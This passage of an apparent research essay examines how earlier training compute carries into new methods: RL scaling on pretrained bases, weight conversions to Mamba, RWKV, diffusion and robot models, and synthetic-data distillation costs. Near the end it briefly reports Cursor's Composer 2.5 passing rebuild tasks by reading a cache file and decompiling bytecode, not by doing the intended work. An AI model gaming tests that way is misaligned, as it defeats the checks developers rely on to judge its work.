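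Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed budget between reinforcement learning and "mid-training", an intermediate stage that continues next-token prediction on harder problems. On problems slightly beyond the original pretraining, models got the best single-attempt scores with 80% of the budget in mid-training. On the hardest problems, models did better with most of the budget in reinforcement learning, but a mixture beat reinforcement learning alone.

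### Why "multiplies" fits better than "adds"

In the chess experiments, the reinforcement learning needed to reach a given score fell steeply as the base model improved. The pretraining and reinforcement learning requirements therefore did not simply add together. If they had, a finished base model would have needed a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and further pretraining would not have reduced it.

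This would be true even if every model had the same slope. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds g points, a model that starts h points ahead needs 10^(h/g) times less of that compute to reach the same score. With a slope of 0.05, a head start of 0.15 reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1,000. The constant gains in *EvoLM* are therefore also compatible with a multiplicative effect. With the steeper slopes that the chess team found, the factor grows as the target score rises.

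Models also reached the same score with more pretraining and less reinforcement learning, or the reverse. A forecast that treats the pretraining compute of today's models as a fixed minimum will therefore be wrong if developers have pretrained more than they needed to. Leaving pretraining out of the forecast would usually be a larger mistake, because it takes a very large amount of reinforcement learning compute to make up for a weak base model.

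Under this law, the exchange rate between inherited and added compute in chess depends on how strong the base model is and how high the target is. The toy rule used earlier was a simple product, so ten times less inherited compute always meant ten times more added compute. A weak model may also never be able to reach some targets. Patel and colleagues derive such a limit for their simple learner, whose lowest possible error halves when pretraining data quadruples. The limit follows partly from their assumption that later training can't change the features learned in pretraining, whereas developers of real models usually update the whole network.

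The most serious objection to reading this as a general need for pretraining is that AlphaZero mastered chess from random play, without pretraining on human games. The joint law ties scores to pretraining, but it describes one method, in which a language model gets an all-or-nothing reward on fixed puzzles, without AlphaZero's self-play and search. The pretraining requirement did not carry over to AlphaZero's method. The chess team didn't try starting from random parameters, and even its shortest pretraining runs had about 200 million tokens. Its results are therefore good evidence about how much a better base model saves under current methods, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a new method could work without one.

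### How far the law reaches

The largest pretraining budget in the chess experiments was about 32,000 times smaller than that of the K2 flagship. The team tested how well the law extends to new sizes by leaving out all the models of one size, refitting the formula and predicting the scores of the omitted models. The typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models. This was the only case that required extrapolating to a larger size, just over three times the next size down. A forecast for a frontier model would have to extrapolate much further.

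The straight line is also only the middle part of an S-shaped curve. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models already scored close to full marks, so their slopes were low even though they had the best pretraining. Fitting the law to those puzzles alone might suggest that strong base models gain less from reinforcement learning. Today's leading models also score close to full marks on many benchmarks, and the formula would give the wrong slope for these.

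Evidence from larger models is mixed on whether size keeps helping. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models consistently needed less compute and data to learn mathematics during reinforcement learning, but this advantage showed signs of levelling off as size increased. If it does level off, using a larger base model would reduce compute and data needs at the frontier by less than the chess law predicts.

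C_RL is also less well defined than pretraining compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) held C_RL roughly fixed and varied the shares for generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the answers. The best split depended on model size and reward type. When simple rules scored the answers, the training reward was often highest with about 72% of the compute going to updates, compared with about 45% when a second neural network scored them. Two developers with equal base models and equal C_RL could therefore get different scores if they divided the compute differently.

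Chess puzzles also differ from most work more fundamentally, because each has one right answer that a program can check immediately. The tests on mathematics and code largely share this advantage. Nobody has published comparable experiments on tasks such as running a research project, where success is slow and hard to judge. Rewards for such tasks are rarer and less reliable, which probably makes a strong base model more valuable, but the 28% share and the chess slopes can't be used to estimate how much more.

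## Moving pretrained weights into a different architecture

All the language models in these experiments were transformers that predicted the next token. Although parameters fit a particular network, researchers have moved pretrained weights into several other architectures without training from scratch, often using a tiny fraction of the original compute. This is possible because those architectures share most of their parts with the transformer.

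### How a conversion works

A transformer is a stack of layers, each consisting mainly of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Attention needs more compute per token as a text gets longer, because it compares each new token with all the previous ones. State-space models such as Mamba, and the closely related linear-attention models, use a fixed-size memory instead, so their compute per token stays constant. Their structure is otherwise much like a transformer's. As *Attention to Mamba* (2026) explains, both designs alternate a part that mixes information across tokens with a part that works within each token, so a conversion only has to replace the first.

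Even the attention block's weights are partly reusable. Attention uses three learned matrices to turn each token into a query q, a key k and a value v. It then adds up the values, weighted by how well each key matches the current query, after a step called softmax has rescaled the matches. Without softmax, and ignoring constants, the same calculation can run one token at a time:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜ and yₜ = qₜhₜ

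Here h is the memory and y is the output. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) copied the three matrices into the matching places in a Mamba block. Removing softmax without making other changes gives poor results, so they also enlarged the memory and trained the new blocks.

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller method in *RADLADS*. They copied Qwen2.5 models into networks that replace attention with RWKV, a linear-attention design. They first trained each new block on 100 million tokens to reproduce the output of the attention block it replaced. They then trained the whole network to match the original model's next-token probabilities, and finished with some training on longer texts. Skipping the block-by-block stage made the result much worse, even with longer training afterwards.

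Goldstein and colleagues think most of a model's knowledge is in its MLPs. When they copied the MLPs but started the attention weights at random, the converted model was worse but still reasonably good. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, the model scored 48% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with copied attention weights but only 26% with random ones, and guessing gives 25%. The two studies probably got different results because Wang and colleagues had no block-by-block stage.

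### Replacing attention

In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) converted Microsoft's Phi-1.5 to a version of Mamba-2. Wang and colleagues converted Llama 3 but kept half of its attention blocks. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 and kept a quarter of its attention blocks.

| Conversion | Tokens used | Share of original pretraining | Score before → after |
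|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, Phi-1.5 | 3 billion | 2% | 64.9 → 62.6, six language tests |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 20 billion | about 0.13% | 8.00 → 7.35, MT-Bench (chat) |
| Goldstein and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | up to 0.7 billion | under 0.005% | 71.7 → 68.2, MMLU |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 2.3 billion | under 0.01% | 58.5 → 55.9, common-sense tests |

Goldstein and colleagues converted the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for less than $2,000. The converted model scored 77.5% on MMLU, compared with 83.4% for the original, but the two scored about the same on several common-sense tests.

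The converted Phi-1.5 also beat the 59.6 average of a similarly sized Mamba-2 model that others had trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens. Training Phi-1.5 and converting it took only 153 billion tokens in total, so the converted model did better with less training, even counting the original training. The two models learned from different data, however, which may explain much of the gap in scores.

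The losses are larger on some harder tasks. When Goldstein and colleagues converted a reasoning model, the converted model's maths scores rose less with longer answers than the original's did. If Ord is right that much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from longer thinking, this is a serious weakness. On texts of 128,000 tokens, however, Chen and colleagues' converted model found facts planted in the text 80% of the time, against 39% for the original.

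They also warn that converting a model on ordinary pretraining text may weaken what it learned in post-training, such as following instructions. A developer might therefore keep the benefits of pretraining but have to repeat some later stages. Converted hybrids typically perform worse than hybrids trained from scratch, and large developers usually pretrain their own. So far, conversion has mostly been useful to teams that can't afford to pretrain a hybrid.

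### Changing the training objective

Diffusion language models usually keep the transformer but change its task. In the most common type, training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. To write, the model starts with blanks and fills in several at a time, which can be faster than writing one token after another.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. A next-token model uses its internal state at one position to predict the token at the next, whereas a diffusion model normally predicts a hidden token from the state at that token's own position. The team kept the next-token arrangement so that the copied weights could go on doing the same job. They then trained the model on 580 billion tokens, against 18 trillion for Qwen's pretraining. By the 6ND rule:

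inherited: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP

added: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (0.58 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

The conversion therefore took about 3.2% of the original pretraining compute. Dream averaged 61.4 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen, but scored 81% on Sudoku, against Qwen's 21%. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, averaged 51.1 on the benchmarks.

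Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, later overtook Dream with a new version of LLaDA, which they trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and which averaged 63.9. The run took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 22 times what Dream added to Qwen but only 70% of Dream's total with Qwen's pretraining included. Starting from Qwen's freely available weights therefore saved Dream's team a great deal of compute, but it saved none if Qwen's pretraining is counted. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the newer model also had a better training recipe and a more favourable way of scoring multiple-choice questions. Even so, it is good evidence that a diffusion model doesn't need inherited weights and can be trained from scratch with about as much compute as a next-token model.

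A developer who wants a diffusion model might still do best to pretrain a next-token model and convert it, if results from small models hold at larger scales. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares small models trained from scratch with equal compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the next-token model averaged 44.5 and the masked diffusion model 40.9. The next-token model had reached 40.5 with less than a third of that compute. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports its best results when diffusion training followed next-token training, though the next-token training required additional compute.

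Conversion has worked at larger scales too. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn that abruptly changing the objective often makes training unstable and badly damages what the model knows. To avoid this, they first treated a next-token model as a diffusion model that fills in blocks of one token, then enlarged the blocks in steps to 4,096 tokens. They trained the model at that size, then reduced the blocks again to make generation faster. After post-training, their 16-billion-parameter model had an average score of 64.3, against 65.8 for its next-token counterpart, and their 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2, against 72.2.

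Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, show that a rough conversion can take little compute. They froze every original weight in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained only small added modules, on at most 102.4 million tokens. Each conversion took about four hours or less on one GPU. The converted models could generate text by diffusion and kept much of the originals' knowledge, but their quality was noticeably lower.

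### Robots that start from language models

Robot control is a bigger change, because the model has to produce movements instead of text. A vision-language-action model starts from a network pretrained on images and text, then trains on recordings of robots at work. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) gives several examples. RT-2 represents movements as text tokens, while π0 combines a new 300-million-parameter action network with a pretrained model about ten times that size. OpenVLA, which is partly built from Llama 2, learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations.

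*VLM4VLA* (2026) compares three such models with copies that started from random weights and had the same robot training. On one set of simulated tasks, the pretrained versions scored 47% to 55% and the copies scored 14% to 18%. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also found that starting from random weights gave much worse results on every benchmark it used. These comparisons don't hold total compute equal, so a model that started from random weights might catch up with far more robot training, though it would probably run out of robot data first.

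*VLA Foundry* (2026) trains a robot model entirely from scratch, but it still starts by training a language model, then adds images and finally actions. Language may not be essential, though. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes another popular family of robot models, which start from networks pretrained on video and predict how a scene will change. Like the language-based family, these models inherit a large pretrained network.

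A bigger or newer network isn't always a better starting point. In tests for *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), only the older PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt, although Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points from changing only the inherited weights through extra pretraining aimed at robot control. But changing the weights too much can do harm. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* that light updates gave a more reliable starting point than retraining all the weights.

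### When inherited weights stop helping

The advantage of inherited weights tends to shrink as the new model trains longer. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) tests this with transformers that run some layers repeatedly before predicting a token. After 120 billion tokens, a model built from Llama's layers was clearly ahead of one that started with random weights. The researchers extended the two loss curves and estimated that they would meet at about 950 billion tokens, though probably later. Leading developers train on many trillions of tokens, so this head start might be worth little to them.

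Studies of "upcycling" suggest the same. Upcycling usually means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying its MLPs to make the initial experts. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) finds that upcycling becomes less efficient as the model gets larger and as its original pretraining gets longer. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) recommends upcycling when the new compute budget is much smaller than the original pretraining budget.

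*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) gives an example in which a model that inherits weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, then trains on 0.4 trillion more, matches a model trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion, so inheritance saves the full 2 trillion tokens. With enough further training, it saves fewer tokens than were used to train the inherited weights, so it can then save compute only for a developer that already has those weights.

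Long pretraining can make weights harder to build on. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) shows that additional pretraining on general web text can lower a model's performance after fine-tuning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that transformers gradually lose the ability to learn, even when the mix of training data stays the same. Larger models keep this ability for longer, but each increase in size helps less. This could limit how long a developer can keep improving one base model.

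### What the successful conversions have in common

Pretrained weights have remained useful after researchers replaced attention, repeated layers, split MLPs into experts, switched from next-token prediction to filling in blanks, or added robot movements as outputs. In nearly all these cases, the new network kept the old one's stack of layers and most of its MLPs. The language models also continued to train on ordinary text, and the robot models still took in images and written instructions.

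Researchers also often adapted the new design to suit the old weights. Goldstein and colleagues changed RWKV until it could imitate attention more closely, and Bick and colleagues removed parts of Mamba-2 that had helped when others trained it from scratch. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that features the transformer lacks bring little benefit when training is this short. These successes are therefore weak evidence about whether pretrained weights could be moved into a design with nothing like a transformer's layers, such as the brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects.

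For changes as modest as these, a forecaster shouldn't expect a new architecture to remove most of the compute requirement. A developer that accepts somewhat lower quality can convert an existing model with additional compute equal to between a few thousandths of a percent and a few percent of what its pretraining took. One that wants the best results may have to pretrain again. The 12-trillion-token diffusion model took roughly as much compute to pretrain as the next-token model it matched.

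## Synthetic data from earlier models

A developer that trains a model from scratch can still depend on earlier compute, because an earlier model may have written, rewritten or selected the training data. The 6ND rule does not include that earlier compute, since it uses the number of training tokens but not their source.

### How earlier models supply data

The most direct way is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning solutions from a partly trained version of R1, and used it to fine-tune small open models from Alibaba and Meta. A student can also learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher outputs. A model can also be its own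 teacher. For Composer 2.5, Cursor took points where the model had gone wrong, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, and inserted a short hint. It then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint.

In rewriting, a model turns a web page into something like a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Most of the facts in the new text come from the page. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from this method.

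Models can also create problems that a program can check. In one of Cursor's methods, an agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes a feature without breaking the rest. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests check whether it succeeded. Cursor used methods like this to give Composer 2.5 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems.

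Finally, a model can grade or filter text that it didn't write. DeepSeek had its V3 model judge some answers against a reference. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that OpenAI recruited more than 260 doctors to write marking schemes that a model can use to grade medical answers. A decision to keep or drop a document carries at most one bit of information, so a filter passes on much less information than a teacher model that writes the document.

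### What generation costs

A teacher with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP to write a token, and a student with n uses about 6n to learn from it. If the teacher was pretrained on D tokens and writes t tokens for the student, then

generation ÷ teacher's pretraining = 2Nt ÷ 6ND = t ÷ 3D.

The ratio of generation compute to pretraining compute doesn't depend on the teacher's size. DeepSeek's samples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total (t), and the teacher was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (D). Generating the samples therefore took 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain the teacher.

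The actual compute use was higher, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each problem and kept only correct ones. It reports using 5,000 chip-hours to create the data, which is still only about 0.2% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3.

The largest Alibaba student had 32 billion parameters. Training it for two or three passes over the samples took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. This training built on Alibaba's pretraining of the student, DeepSeek's pretraining of the teacher and R1's reinforcement learning, which together used over 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The added compute, including generating the samples, was less than 1/2,000 of that.

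Generating a token takes more compute than training the student on it once if the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. The total also becomes large at the scale of pretraining. A rewriter has to read the original and write the new version, which takes about 4N FLOP per token if the two are equally long. Producing 10 trillion tokens, the amount of synthetic text in the K2 corpus, would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, or 3% of the K2 flagship's pretraining compute. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriter, it would take 70%.

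Some of this compute may cost a developer almost nothing extra. Developers need enough chips to serve users at the busiest times, and Patel and AJ report that at least one developer generates synthetic data on these chips when demand is low.

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well by practising as by copying. It applied reinforcement learning directly to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and compared the result with the same base model trained on R1's outputs:

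| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The direct run lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts in each, and produced a worse model than the student. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the run used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, at least twice as much as generating the samples and training the student.

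It did so only because R1 already existed. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own reinforcement learning took about 70 times as much compute as the direct run. DeepSeek didn't test whether the smaller model would have caught up if its own reinforcement learning had used that much compute. It might not have, since models with 7 and 16 billion parameters gained little on AIME from reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's early experiments. Distillation, by contrast, brought a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score.

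A larger study of when distillation pays comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned to match their teachers' next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, so the teachers didn't have to write anything. Leaving out some smaller terms, the compute is

total ≈ 6nD_S + 2ND_S + 6ND_T,

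where D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from and D_T the number used to pretrain the teacher. The terms cover the student's training, the teacher's predictions and the teacher's own training.

Suppose a 10-billion-parameter teacher trains on 200 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter student trains on 100 billion. Training the student takes 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, generating the teacher's predictions takes 2 × 10²¹, and training the teacher takes 12 × 10²¹. With one student, training the teacher accounts for more than 80% of the total. If a hundred students use the same teacher, its training adds 0.12 × 10²¹ FLOP per student.

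Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can beat ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, putting all the compute into ordinary training of the student works better. Even with a free teacher, ordinary training catches up once the student has enough data and compute. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because the teacher's predictions are too hard for the student to imitate.

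The law covers the error in predicting text, so it may not hold for reasoning. If it does, distillation greatly reduces the compute a follower needs, but not the total compute, including the teacher's, needed to reach a given level of performance for the first time.

### Rewritten text in pretraining

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of real and synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on web text, and models trained only on textbooks that a model wrote from a few keywords did notably worse.

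The 5- to 10-fold speed-up doesn't include the compute used for rewriting. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, which needs about 28 billion FLOP to read and write a token, while training a 1-billion-parameter student on that token takes 6 billion. If a third of the training tokens are rewritten and only one student is trained on them, the compute per training token rises about 2.6-fold, which reduces the speed-up to about 2- to 4-fold.

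A smaller rewriter would keep more of the saving, and it seems to work just as well. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes turn web pages into maths problems. A 6.2-billion-parameter student's average benchmark score was 14.4 with a 270-million-parameter rewriter, 16.9 with a 1-billion-parameter one and 16.7 with a 27-billion-parameter one. But one complicated prompt needed a 4-billion-parameter rewriter, and *BeyondWeb* puts the point of diminishing returns at about 3 billion.

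*BeyondWeb* also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of the paper's data matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, started from better web pages than the comparison used, so rewriting can't account for all of this 7.7-fold gain.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, do charge for the rewriting. For a student with N parameters, a rewriter with N_r, and a share R of the D training tokens rewritten, their total is

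C = 6ND + 4N_r RD.

When the compute used for rewriting is counted, the best share of rewritten text for general web prediction rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to an estimated 32% at 10²². One reason is that rewriting takes a smaller share of the compute as students grow. In the largest run, SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrote text for a 22-billion-parameter student, and the rewriting took less than 2% of the compute.

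Rewritten text can give a student model new abilities as well as better style. The web pages in this experiment contained little good code, but SmolLM2, which rewrote them, had been trained on large collections of code. At 10²² FLOP, a student trained only on the rewrites had a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on programming tests, compared with 1.04 for a student trained only on the original pages. Roberts and colleagues think the students were learning maths and code indirectly from the rewriter's knowledge. Training SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times as much as training the student, and they leave this compute out of their formula.

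### When more samples stop helping

A teacher can go on producing text indefinitely, but its answers to the same questions become repetitive. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, kept the teacher and a set of about 2,000 questions fixed and varied the number of correct answers per question from 1 to 32. The student's accuracy P followed

P(r) ≈ P∞ − A r^(−α),

where r is the number of answers per question and P∞ is a ceiling set by the teacher and the questions. The reason is that later answers mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. If a useful technique appears in 1% of a teacher's answers to a question, 32 answers have a 28% chance of including it. If the teacher never uses the technique, no number of answers will.

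A stronger teacher raises the highest score a student can reach. On maths, the best student reached 42% with DeepSeek-V3.1 as its teacher and 34% with the weaker Qwen2.5-72B. By contrast, bigger models brought little benefit in rewriting, probably because a rewriter takes its content from existing text, while a teacher has to work out the answer itself.

At large budgets, student models improved more with additional real questions than with additional answers to existing questions. For the same total number of examples, having the teacher model generate new questions from existing ones worked less well than collecting more answers.

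In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) got more variety by combining ideas from different web documents into new maths questions. They continued training Meta's Llama models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of these questions and their answers. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% on MATH and the 3-billion-parameter model 60.0%, both close to what the team had predicted from its fitted curves.

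The same curves imply that gains would begin to fade at around 300 billion tokens. This is weak evidence of where the limit is, because 300 billion is 67 times the largest amount used in the experiment. The curves also imply that the 3-billion-parameter model would overtake the 8-billion one by the trillion-token mark, which seems unlikely.

### Model collapse

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues warned of "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and each model generates 10,000 documents to train the next, repeating each fact, on average, as often as it appeared in its own training data. The first set has a 37% chance of omitting the fact. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%, and once it has, no later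 model can recover it.

Mixing in real data prevents this loss. If the original documents stay in every training set, each new model is trained on the fact again. In both Kang's and Roberts's experiments, the best mixtures for general text were about two thirds real data.

Kang and colleagues looked for signs of model collapse after a single round of training on synthetic data. Rewritten text caused no degradation, but mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. This makes sense because each rewrite starts from a real page, whereas the textbooks had to come from what the model had already learned. Results from one round can't establish what would happen after ten.

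Real text is also becoming harder to identify. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 to reduce the amount of text written by language models. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but it noticed that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have benefited from the compute used to train OpenAI's models, without DeepSeek intending it.

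Checking the data is the other main defence. If a teacher answers only 10% of problems correctly, 90% of its unchecked answers are wrong, but a perfect checker would remove all of those. If the checker instead accepts every correct answer and 5% of the incorrect ones, the training set contains 4.5 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, which makes 31% of it wrong.

A checker can fail even when it runs real tests, as Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows. In one feature-deletion task, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Both solutions could pass the tests without giving the model the programming practice Cursor wanted. Cursor found them using monitoring agents.

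### Whether students can pass their teachers

If students could never be better than their teachers, synthetic data would help followers catch up but wouldn't help the leader. None of DeepSeek's distilled models matched R1 on the tests above, and Guo and colleagues' students also performed well below their teachers. But both groups of students were much smaller than their teachers and were trained mainly to copy them.

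Students have outperformed their teachers when they had something besides the teacher's output to learn from. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter student predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, although it was slightly worse on average. Two thirds of the student's training data was real text. In *ChartVerse* (2026), a student outperformed its 30-billion-parameter teacher at answering questions about charts. The developers had tied each question to a known answer and filtered the questions by how often a model got them wrong. A better teacher still helped, as 100,000 samples from a 235-billion-parameter model were more useful than 600,000 from the smaller one.

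Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closest to a model improving on its own output. They gave each student model only 5 billion tokens of real text. The rewriter was a model of the same size, trained on this text in a single pass, so it could not add much outside knowledge. Training on the real text alone stopped helping after about three passes. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, adding the rewrites produced a better model than the best run on real text alone. For the largest student, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest compute budget to 71% at the largest.

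The rewriter had a little outside help, since the team taught it to rewrite using 1,000 documents produced by the much larger GLM-5.2. The compute totals also leave out the rewriter's pretraining, but that took only as much compute as one pass of the student through the real text, and the budgets went up to 24 passes. Including it would change little, because extra passes through the real text had stopped helping. When real text is scarce, a developer can therefore use compute to get more out of the text it has.

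### Sutton and Javed's objection

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that synthetic data is "a big mistake". Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* connects this view with their plan to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so any model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating.

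If they are right, text from a model can contain only what that model's approximation captured, along with its errors. Guo and colleagues' ceiling is a small example. The objection is strongest for a system that must deal with new situations, where a teacher model trained on old data cannot produce useful training data.

It is much weaker for tasks like Cursor's. A model chooses which feature to delete, but people wrote the code and the tests, and a real computer runs the result. The student gets feedback on what its own program did, which is a kind of experience. The same-size rewriting experiment also counts against rejecting all synthetic data, because the student improved without any new observations. Sutton and Javed could reply that it only got better at predicting a fixed collection of text, which is far from what they want to build.

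### What followers would lose without leaders' outputs

Companies that sell access to leading models generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Where these restrictions work, the amount followers slow down indicates how much they rely on leaders' compute. Losing the outputs should barely slow a follower that could easily have trained its own teacher model, but others should fall behind.

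DeepSeek's costs suggest that a company with a base model as good as V3 could easily afford to replace a teacher. The experimental version of R1 that learned without any demonstrations took 101,000 chip-hours to train, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, and creating the training samples cost another $10,000. The main barrier is the base model, whose pretraining took more than 25 times as many chip-hours as the R1 experiment. DeepSeek's own small models gained little from reinforcement learning, so a company with only a 7-billion-parameter model would have lost much more without a teacher.

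Restrictions also leave other routes open. R1's licence lets anyone use it, and answers from closed models spread across the web, where later crawls collect them. If a follower does slow down, the cause may be hard to identify, because a shortage of chips would slow it down whether or not it could copy a rival. Patel and AJ predicted in 2025 that export controls would limit how many attempts and how much data Chinese laboratories could generate in the medium term, although they thought this didn't matter yet.

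### When the compute compounds

The benefits of compute compound when a model's outputs help train a better model, which then produces better outputs. This requires some source of correction besides the teacher, such as tests, known answers or real text. Cursor's approach can compound in this way because a stronger model can create harder tasks while tests still determine what counts as success. A frontier developer can benefit even without a stronger model to copy. But the evidence covers only a round or two of this process and doesn't show how long the gains would continue.

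Plain imitation mostly saves compute for developers who follow the first. The student model gets closer to an existing teacher model's performance with a small fraction of the compute, but someone had to train the teacher. Forecasts of when the first system will reach some level of capability should therefore include the teacher's compute, while forecasts of when others will follow can leave most of it out if those developers can get the teacher's outputs.

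Synthetic data could also connect two methods that share no weights. DeepSeek's teacher was a mixture of experts and its students were dense networks of various sizes, but nothing about the samples depended on this difference in architecture. A language model might even write the practice tasks or grade the attempts for a successor that learned by acting rather than from text, though Sutton and Javed's objection would matter most here.

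A new method that relies on synthetic data from earlier models wouldn't necessarily inherit the full compute requirement of today's models. SmolLM2 took about 5% of the compute of the K2 flagship, and it was a good enough rewriter for a student thirteen times its size. The 3-billion-parameter rewriter that learned from 5 billion tokens took about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of the flagship's compute. But producing solutions to very hard problems may take a frontier model, because the teacher has to solve the problems at least occasionally.

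A new method requires the earlier model's compute only if it can't get suitable data any other way. The student models in these experiments could also learn from ordinary web text, though usually with more compute. So for pretraining, synthetic data has so far been more a way to save compute than a requirement. That could change if developers run out of real text, since Roberts and colleagues' students eventually got worse with more passes over the same pages.

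## How machine translation and speech recognition switched to neural models

Machine translation and speech recognition are the standard examples of a reset, although neither field broke completely with its earlier methods. In the 2010s, engineers in both fields dropped statistical models that they had refined for decades and trained neural networks from random parameters. If changes of method usually go this way, the compute already used to train language models may not contribute to whatever comes next. However, the first successful deep-learning speech recognisers learned from labels that the old recognisers had produced, and both fields have since gone back to building on pretrained models.

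### The phrase-based system

Before the switch, the best translation systems were "phrase-based". Given a foreign sentence f, such a system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is how likely the sentence is as English, and the second is how likely f is as a translation of it. A separate model estimates each factor, and each model needs its own training text.

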